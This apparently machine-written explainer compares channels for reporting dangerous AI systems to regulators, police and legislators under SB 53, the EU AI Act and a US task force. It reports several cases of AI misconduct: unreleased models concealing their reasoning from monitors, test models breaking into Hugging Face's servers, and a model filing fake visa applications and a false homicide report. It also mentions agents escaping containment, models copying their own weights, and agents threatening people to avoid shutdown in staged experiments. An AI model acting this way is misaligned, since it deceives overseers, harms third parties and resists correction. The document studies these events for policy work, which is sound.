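# Reporting Dangerous AI Systems to Regulators, Police and Legislators Instead of Acting Alone

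## What does reporting a dangerous AI system mean, and what is the alternative?

Reporting a dangerous AI system means giving information about it to a public body that has legal authority or the power to investigate, such as a regulator, a police force or a legislature. The alternative is unilateral action, which means trying to stop or disable the system, or stop the people building it, on one's own judgement and without legal authority. Most people who worry about AI will never do either, but a small number, chiefly those who work on the most capable models, face this choice in practice.

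Suppose that an employee of an AI developer, the company that trains a model and controls it before release, is testing a model still in training. She comes to believe that it behaves dangerously and conceals this from the people who monitor it. Her managers have listened to her and intend to carry on. Real employees have described a similar situation. In November 2026 the news outlet Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had concealed how they reached their answers or had given human monitors misleading explanations. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, employees also told Axios that they feared their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if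 doing so harmed its own interests. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, another summary of the Axios report, some of the insiders want training halted, while others think the problem can be fixed.

### Where reporting ends and unilateral action begins

The steps open to the employee differ in who decides about the model afterwards.

| What she does | Who then decides about the model | Category |
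|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager, or uses the developer's internal channel for concerns | The developer | Internal complaint |
| Tells a regulator, the police or a legislator | A public body, within its powers | Reporting |
| Resigns, speaks publicly or talks to a journalist | The developer, under whatever pressure follows | In between |
| Publishes the model's files, sabotages the training or shuts the system down without permission | She does | Unilateral action |

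A person who reports a dangerous AI system supplies information for somebody else's decision rather than carrying out her own. Whether an act is unilateral depends on whether the person has permission to do it. An engineer whose job includes halting faulty training runs acts within her employer's authority when she halts one, but a colleague without that permission who does the same thing acts unilaterally.

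A complaint to a manager is not yet reporting, because a developer is not a public body, but legislators have covered both in the same law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff and to give anyone who uses it a monthly update. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also lists those to whom these staff may disclose a serious danger without retaliation. The list includes the state Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not journalists.

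That omission is one reason resigning, speaking publicly and going to the press fall between the two categories. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay on the failings of the industry's safety culture. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes and endorses the essay. Robinson did not disable anything, so he did not act unilaterally in the sense used here. But no office has a duty to examine an essay or an anonymous interview with Axios.

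Publicity can still reach the authorities indirectly. IBTimes UK reported that after the Axios article appeared, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Whether this route works depends on who happens to take an interest. An employee who resigns also loses access to evidence that a regulator might later want to see.

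### Who acts alone

Four kinds of actor can intervene on their own, and they differ a good deal in what they know and what they could damage.

A developer might use its own AI against its rivals. Writers on AI safety call the extreme version a pivotal act, a single drastic step that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. They usually imagine the first group with very powerful AI taking this step. The idea is hypothetical, and critics object that even planning such a step would frighten competitors into taking greater risks.

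An insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor of a developer, can sabotage a system or leak confidential material about it. Insiders have access that nobody else has, and they often know the most about the danger. People disagree about when raising a concern becomes leaking. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes one such dispute. OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information. They saw the dismissals as punishment for putting safety first, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI itself had brought in. Leaking model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, would be far more serious. An insider who published them to prove a point would make the dangerous system available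 to everyone. If the leak caused death or injury, it would be a critical safety incident under SB 53, and frontier developers must report such incidents to the state.

Outsiders cannot reach the model, and some have attacked property or people instead. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man faced charges of attempted murder and arson over an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that the authorities traced his motive to his views on the risks of AI, and that he allegedly then went to the company's headquarters and threatened the people inside. Even on the authorities' account, the attack stopped no AI system. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, which both campaign over the risks of AI, condemned the violence. The charges were still allegations in July, when a judge set the date of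 a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The remaining actor is an AI system that takes a step nobody instructed it to take. This concern applies mainly to AI agents, which carry out tasks through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account and can therefore do damage directly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Much of the press described the models as "going rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that such language confuses autonomy with a badly specified reward on a task that people had set. She has a point. People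 chose the goal and had loosened the models' refusals for the test, so the models acted "without instruction" only in the sense that nobody ordered the break-in. The case also fits the definition of unilateral action poorly, because the models broke in to raise a test score, not to stop dangerous AI. It is included here because no one with authority over Hugging Face's servers had approved the break-in.

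### Frontier models and loss of control

The most advanced AI models keep changing, so legislators define "frontier" models by the amount of computation used to train them. SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves several duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Compute is only a proxy for danger. In the findings at the start of AGORA's copy of the law, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

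Loss of control means, roughly, that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct it, but published definitions vary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two influential ones. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act describes a risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition covers systems that have come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. That would include a model that developers can't reliably predict but can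 still switch off, which the Safety Report's definition would exclude.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research group Apollo Research, addresses this range by grading events. A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain, bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and strict loss of control is permanent. Some forms may involve no single event. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an account in which people gradually lose control through drift and dependency as they take less part in running society, and it would be hard to say when anyone should report such a loss.

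The evidence for loss of control is also weaker than the term's prominence might suggest. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated the evidence as a whole "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Many of the tests took place in artificial settings, and no study was sound enough to establish firmly that a model had one of the dangerous properties. However, the assessment only covers models up to mid-2025, more than a year before the systems that worried the Axios sources. An employee who reports a fear of loss of control is therefore using a term that experts define in several ways, for a danger that they have so far measured poorly.

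### Hazards, incidents and crimes

The channels open to her depend on what she has found. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that has not yet caused harm but "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", in the OECD's wording as given by the trade association techUK. A crime is an act that the criminal law punishes, whether or not it has done any harm yet.

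Police and prosecutors handle crimes, and incidents trigger the rules that require companies to notify a public office. It is less clear where to report hazards, although a warning is most useful before the harm occurs. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked in *Message Incoming* where a whistleblower at an AI company would go, and proposed that Congress set up a national hub to receive reports of both hazards and incidents, at a cost of $10–25 million a year.

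SB 53 is mostly an incident law. Three of the four events it classes as critical safety incidents involve actual harm. The exception is a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The exception comes close to what the employee believes she has seen, but it does not cover deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If she caught the model in one of the developer's own deception tests, she has found a hazard and probably not an incident.

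She has probably not found a crime either. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for 20-year prison terms for anyone who develops artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The proposal would be largely unnecessary if building such a system were already a crime. Sabotage usually is a crime, so if she disabled the model herself, the police might well have grounds to investigate her but not her employer.

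### What a report needs in order to work

Reporting averts harm only if someone who knows about the danger reports it, and the recipient understands the report, has the power to act on it, and acts in time. Reporting fails if any of these four conditions isn't met, so modest weaknesses compound. If each condition held four times out of five, given that the ones before it had held, reporting would succeed in only about two cases in five.

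Before a model's release, nearly everyone who knows about it works for the developer. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* makes this point about internal deployment, where many catastrophic risks could emerge long before the public sees a model. It also found a weakness in OpenAI's whistleblowing channels, because reports went through the legal team that would have to respond to them on the company's behalf.

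*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government body needs in order to use safety information. The paper covers reports from developers, but the list also applies to reports from individuals. The body needs technical competence, resources, legal authority and enough security to keep sensitive material from spreading. It also needs independence, because an agency with the power to act may have reasons not to. Competence would matter a great deal in the employee's case. Uuk and colleagues found that even published experiments on strategic deception leave open whether a model was deceiving in pursuit of a goal or matching patterns under artificial prompts. An official with a few pages of test logs would face the same ambiguity, and the developer might also have assured them that nothing is wrong.

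Time is the condition the law quantifies most, at least for developers. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline comes later if a model conceals its behaviour well. Neither deadline limits how long the authority can take to respond to the report.

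## Which regulators take reports about dangerous AI systems?

No regulator takes every kind of report about a dangerous AI system. California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office have the most developed channels, but both mainly receive notices from developers about harm that has already happened. An insider reporting a hazard has better prospects with the California Attorney General or the AI Office's whistleblower tool, though these routes are less prominent. The US federal government began demanding that companies disclose incidents in October 2026, but in mid-November it was still working out how they should report them.

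*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counted only four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. These mandates don't all address the same danger. China's 2023 rule requires providers of generative AI to open a channel for users' complaints and to report illegal content to the government. Neither requirement has much to do with a model escaping its developer's control.

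### What California's Office of Emergency Services receives

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, to run a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. Frontier developers must use it, and any member of the public may. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires the report to include the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

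The hardest part is explaining why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The table lists the four kinds, the harm each requires and what each leaves out.

| Event | Harm that must have occurred | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them | Death or bodily injury | A theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone |
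| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it | A danger that somebody notices in time |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | A model that escapes control and damages only data or property |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk | Deception in a test designed to elicit it, or deception that raises the risk less than that |

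The second and fourth events depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets conditions beyond the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The damage must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and cases where the model did not materially contribute to the damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

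The second event in the definition is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but the law doesn't specify whether that harm must itself reach the threshold. The natural reading is that it must, because a risk of 50 deaths has hardly materialised if one person is injured. A lawyer for the state could argue that a smaller harm from the same danger is enough, though a developer's lawyer would dispute that.

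The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the definition leaves out. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the state laws on incidents don't capture what happened there. A break-in at another company's servers counts as one of the first three events only if it injures somebody or does catastrophic damage. The fourth could apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether they had. This is a serious gap, because many people would expect a law on dangerous AI to cover an AI system attacking a company that had no part in the test.

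### Deadlines, secrecy and what the office does next

The report due within 15 days goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the developer may amend it later. But when there is imminent danger to life, the developer must report within 24 hours and can choose any authority that has jurisdiction and suits the incident, so the Office of Emergency Services may never receive that earlier report.

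The law doesn't define when an incident counts as discovered. Someone who reads a suspicious log may need three weeks of analysis to conclude that the model was deceiving its monitors and that the deception raised the risk of catastrophe. If discovery means reaching that conclusion, a developer with slower analysts gets more time to report.

Under SB 53, the office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public. It therefore doesn't have to read a report from an outside researcher or an anxious user, even a well-documented one. Once the office has reviewed a report, it may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not require the office to investigate or to reply to the person who sent the report.

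The reports are exempt from California's public records law. This exemption protects commercial secrets and details that could help an attacker, but it also makes the channel hard for outsiders to judge. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, the public has no official information about how many reports the office has received or what they were about.

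Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. For a company just over the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Frontier developers with lower revenue must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

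### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

One part of SB 53 does cover hazards. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes in writing. The office must restrict access to staff who need it.

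While a model is still used only inside the company, the quarterly summary may be the state's only advance notice of a danger. But the developer writes that summary, and also designed the assessments it covers. If managers have dismissed an employee's concern, their summary is unlikely to state it forcefully. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would often include an optimistic reading of ambiguous test results.

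### The Attorney General's channel for safety staff

In California, the employee who believes her model is concealing its behaviour would do better to report to the Attorney General. The part of SB 53 that covers staff does not require a critical safety incident or a death. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. She can use the state's existing whistleblower hotline, and the law bars her employer from retaliating.

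The second ground is broad because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then comply with it. If the framework promises a certain test before the company uses a model extensively in-house and managers skip the test, the company has violated the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. A missing test is also much easier to prove than a model's intentions, and an official with no training in machine learning can check it. An employee with both kinds of evidence would do well to report both.

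This channel also protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour fits that description, but an engineer on another team who sees the same logs may not. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which concerns violations of law and so would help less if the danger were real but legal.

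The Attorney General has much the same freedom as the emergency office in handling staff reports. He may pass them on to other parts of government, and from January 2027 he must publish an anonymised annual summary. Unlike the emergency office, he can also sue for the penalties.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Illinois's SB 315 also includes reporting duties for developers.

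The same few companies fall under these laws, so they will probably report by the shortest deadline. A developer that has to describe an incident to New York within three days has little reason to wait another twelve before telling California, if the incident meets both definitions.

Federal rules could replace those in California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. The law also lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. Developers can then comply with that instead, even if it doesn't require any reports to California.

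### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's rule covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Once Article 73 applies, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, will have to report to national regulators.

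Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list is wider than California's in most respects. A single death qualifies however the model contributed to it, and serious property damage qualifies even if no one is injured and the damage is below a billion dollars. But the list has no equivalent of California's provision on deception, and it covers only harm that has already happened.

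People disagree over the definition because legislators wrote it for AI systems and then applied it to models. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or an agent, while a model is the trained component inside it. If one company builds an agent on another company's model and the agent does damage, the model's provider can argue that the system malfunctioned and the model didn't. The words "directly or indirectly" weaken that argument but don't defeat it.

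Unreleased models are a greater problem, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a strict reading, Article 55 would not cover an incident during the training of an unreleased model, or most of what worries the employee. On a broader reading, a provider's duty to manage systemic risk extends to development, when the model is easier to fix. The broader reading fits the Act's purpose better, but a company facing a fine could reasonably argue for the strict one.

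The code of practice that accompanies the Act is closer to the broader reading and specifies "undue delay" in days. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other kinds of serious harm. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Neither appears in the statutory definition, and California would not require a report of either unless somebody was hurt or the event met its test for deception. Signing the code is voluntary, so a company that doesn't sign can insist on the narrower statutory wording.

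The AI Office has to keep what it learns confidential, including trade secrets. It can follow up by requesting documents and evaluating a model itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, far more than California's maximum fine.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

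In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider. They can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents. The office can ask them questions through an encrypted inbox without knowing who they are. This helps when the evidence is ambiguous, because an official who receives only an anonymous letter can't ask how a test worked.

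The tool is for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, so a reporter has to connect the danger to a rule. Article 55 makes this easier because it also obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If managers have seen evidence of dangerous behaviour and decided to carry on, an employee can report a failure to mitigate. The tool therefore covers hazards that the incident rule misses. The doubt about unreleased models applies here too, but an employee does not have to settle it before writing. She needs only a reasonable suspicion, and the AI Office can decide whether it has jurisdiction.

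An American employee of an American company can use the tool if her employer offers its models in the EU, as the largest developers do. But EU law may not protect her job in California if she does.

### The federal disclosure order of October 2026

Until October 2026, the US government had no rule requiring AI developers to report incidents. Axios reported in September that the administration's framework for overseeing the most powerful models contained no process for public incident reporting. The White House showed companies the final version at an August meeting but didn't let them photograph it, so they were working partly from memory. Congress had not passed a law that defined an incident or assigned anyone to investigate one.

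The change came after Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and found no compromise of its systems. A Polish report, RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, adds that the model also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

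On 9 October Axios published a statement by the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had announced five days earlier. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI. In the statement, the force called notifying the authorities and repairing the harm a national security obligation that companies could not opt out of. According to RMF24's account of the statement, companies must report any incident immediately, work with the institutions affected and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's leaders as warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

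The legal basis for this demand is unclear, although it sounds like a binding order. Neither Aydogan nor RMF24 names a statute behind it, and both report that it specified no penalties. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that the president's announcement did not specify what authority the force would have. The White House Accord, which six AI companies had signed in late September, can't supply that authority either, since Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page commitment. A federal body generally needs a law to impose a new duty on private companies, and the force has not publicly cited one. It is hard to say what offence a developer would commit by ignoring the demand, but it would take a political risk, and perhaps a commercial one if it sells to the government.

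Officials' later remarks support this reading. A week after the statement, the force held its first official meeting and, according to a White House account that Stan cites, discussed no new laws or rules. On 17 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the force's chair, used the visa applications to explain why the force was, in the words of MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), "considering" mandatory reporting. That wording suggests companies did not already have an enforceable duty to report.

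Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence and a vice chair of the force, is responsible for building the reporting system. Stan reports that it should warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and other problems. That list includes events that have hurt nobody, so a finished system could be broader than either California's or the EU's. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that at a meeting on 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for developers' reports. The administration and the Accord's signatories met on 3 December and agreed dates for auditors, board committees and internal controls, but the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) include no date for incident reporting. The force's 120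 days began when it adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so its work is due to end in mid-February 2027.

The task force has also changed its tone. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials at the November meeting urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* says the relief is for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. Relief for victims would bring in reports from people with good reason to complain about a developer, whereas relief for developers would mean the government giving up its power to punish them in exchange for information. CNA's account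 of the same meeting also mentions sparing critical infrastructure providers legal consequences, which makes Geller's version somewhat more likely, though officials may have discussed both.

None of these accounts describes how an individual can report to the force. SB 53 protects safety staff who disclose a danger to "a federal authority", so the employee could write to the force, but its published plans concern reports from companies.

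### The FTC, the SEC, CISA and CAISI

Four other federal bodies can receive parts of the picture. Three of them take information from individuals, each for its own purposes.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes complaints from anyone about unfair or deceptive business practices. Telling customers that a model is safe while holding evidence that it isn't might be a deceptive practice, though a model's dangerous behaviour in a laboratory is not one in itself. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, and Shorouk News reports that within days of the Accord the commission was preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety. For now, the FTC is probably the federal body with the clearest power to penalise a developer for what it has told the public.

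The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes tips about violations of securities law, including anonymous ones if the tipster has a lawyer. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the tipster between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. An insider would have to show that the company misled its investors, for instance by concealing a known danger while raising money. The SEC has experienced investigators and a working system for handling confidential tips, which is more than any AI-specific body in the US can offer, but its investigators would examine the company's disclosures rather than the model.

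The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) receives reports of cyberattacks and software flaws. It is a suitable place to report for a company that an AI agent has broken into, or for a researcher who has found the weakness the agent used. CISA isn't set up to judge whether a model is deceiving its developer. Information sharing also depends partly on a 2015 law that shields companies from some legal risks, and CNA reported in November that the law was due to expire in December. In July the administration announced a separate group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share the vulnerabilities that advanced models find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group deals with weaknesses in other people's software, but models can pose other dangers too.

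The fourth body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is best able to understand a technical report about a model. It is part of the Department of Commerce and tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In May 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Google, xAI and Microsoft signed testing deals with it, and its deals with Anthropic and OpenAI continued. CAISI is not a regulator, and a developer can decline to give it a model. An insider could tell its testers what behaviour to look for, which might help if they were about to examine the same model, but the testers would have no power to act on what they found.

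### The UK's AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom is in a similar position, with no regulator generally responsible for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested these models since 2023 and has staff who could interpret the employee's logs. But the institute is not a regulator. It works with developers by agreement and can't compel them to report incidents or fine them for failing to do so. The UK's regulators are organised by subject, so the Information Commissioner's Office, for example, would take a report that a model had leaked personal data.

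The bodies with the most technical knowledge, such as the British and American institutes, tend to depend on developers' goodwill, while those with legal powers tend to know less about models. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, at least formally, because it can both evaluate a model and penalise its provider.

### Channels for outside researchers and users

CNA notes that AI companies often disclosed agent breakouts only weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Yet researchers and users have the fewest official channels for reporting. In California they can report only critical safety incidents, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, might not read them.

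People can also report to the developer. SB 53 requires every transparency report on a new frontier model to include a way to contact the company. Wei and Heim found that not all developers had a channel for reporting harm, and that the existing forms did not always include a question about what had happened. Complaining to the developer makes sense for an ordinary flaw, since only the developer can repair the model, but it is less useful when the developer already knows about the problem.

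The remaining option is a public database. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. Anyone can submit a report to them, and they publish a selection. Wei and Heim call them good first steps but find that they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, partly because industry takes little part. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Because these databases publish reports, they are also a poor place to send a dangerous flaw that nobody has fixed. Wei and Heim distinguish between safety hazards, which people need to share to learn from them, and security weaknesses, which can help an attacker if shared. A reliable way to make a model assist with a weapon is both, so a researcher who finds one should give the details privately to the developer and a competent public body.

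### Would a national hub work better?

Several proposals would replace this scattered arrangement with a central body. The hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed in 2024 would take reports of hazards and incidents. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* to improve how the government tracks AI incidents and risks. In September Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

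With a single reporting hub, people could report a problem without first working out whether it was an incident, a breach of securities law or a software flaw. The hub could also combine evidence from different sources. A user, a hacked company and an employee may each hold part of the evidence about one model, and no existing US body is likely to see all three parts.

Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries, from nuclear power and aviation to pesticides and healthcare. They found that few reporting systems are designed both to learn from incidents and to hold companies to account, because the two goals require opposite designs. Companies report their own mistakes more freely to a body that can't fine them. The Federal Aviation Administration handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. The National Transportation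 Safety Board, which investigates crashes, also has no regulatory power, and this has made companies more willing to take part. Markey's board would be a similar body if Congress gave it investigators but no power to punish.

That lesson applies better to companies than to whistleblowers. A pilot who tells NASA about an error is often describing his own conduct, so immunity encourages him to speak. A whistleblower is reporting her employer's conduct and wants somebody to act, so a body that only collects lessons would give her little reason to take the risk. But regulators may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on them. The Super Intelligence Force could have the same kind of problem, because its task includes keeping the United States ahead in AI.

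A single hub would probably need two parts, a non-punitive channel for companies to report near misses and a separate one that takes insiders' reports to a regulator. Most of the industries in the study have more than one reporting system, and pesticide reporting alone involves farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several federal agencies. The hub's main advantage would be giving companies and insiders one place to report.

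### The main channels compared

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions. The table applies these to the main channels open in December 2026 and to the federal system still being built. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not.

| Dimension | California emergency office | California Attorney General | EU incident reports | EU whistleblower tool | Super Intelligence Force | AI Incident Database |
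|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mostly learning, with fines for silence | Accountability | Both | Accountability | Unsettled | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers and the public, to a state agency | Safety staff, to a state law officer | Model providers, to the AI Office | People who work with a provider, to the AI Office | Developers, to the White House force | Anyone, to a private organisation |
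| Type of incident | Safety, and some security | Safety, or a breach of SB 53 | Safety, rights, and security under the code | Any breach of the AI Act | Mainly security so far | Safety and rights |
| Level of risk | Harm, plus some deception | Hazards and above | Harm | Any level, if a rule is at stake | Probably near misses and harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement of reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public | Voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary | Declared mandatory, with no stated penalty | Voluntary |
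| Anonymity | Exempt from public records law | Confidential | Confidential | Anonymous if the reporter wishes | Not announced | Reporter can withhold a name |
| What follows | Review, possible referral, annual summary | Possible referral or lawsuit, annual summary | Requests for documents, evaluation, fines | Questions to the reporter, possible investigation | Not settled | Publication |

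## When can the police act?

The police can act when they suspect a crime or when someone is in imminent danger. In most places, building a dangerous AI model meets neither condition. American, British and Australian law contain no general offence of training a model that might escape its developer's control, and a danger that could arise next year does not entitle officers to force entry now. The police could do little about an employee's suspicion that her model is deceiving its monitors, but they could act on a hospital's report that an AI agent had just disabled its systems.

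Some laws punish people for creating a risk, even if no one gets hurt. In Pennsylvania it is a crime to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury, and New York has similar offences. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has no general offence of this kind. Since 2022, England and Wales have had a broad statutory offence of public nuisance. It covers acts that create a risk of serious harm to the public, if the person responsible intends that result or is reckless about it, and carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

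As written, that offence could cover a manager who kept running a model after his staff had warned him about it, but this use of the law is untested. The prosecutor would have to prove the risk beyond reasonable doubt, using a kind of evidence that Uuk and colleagues rated as weak. The manager could also plead a reasonable excuse, for instance that government testers had examined the model and had not objected.

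### Offences that an AI incident could involve

More criminal laws apply once an AI system has done something. The table lists the most relevant US federal offences.

| Offence | State of mind the prosecutor must prove | AI event that might fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised computer access | Intent to gain the access | An agent breaks into another company's servers | Perhaps nobody intended the break-in |
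| Threats and blackmail | At least recklessness for threats, intent to extort for blackmail | An agent threatens someone who plans to shut it down | The known cases come from staged experiments |
| Wire fraud | Intent to cheat someone out of money or property | An agent lies to customers to obtain payments | Many false statements by agents seek no money |
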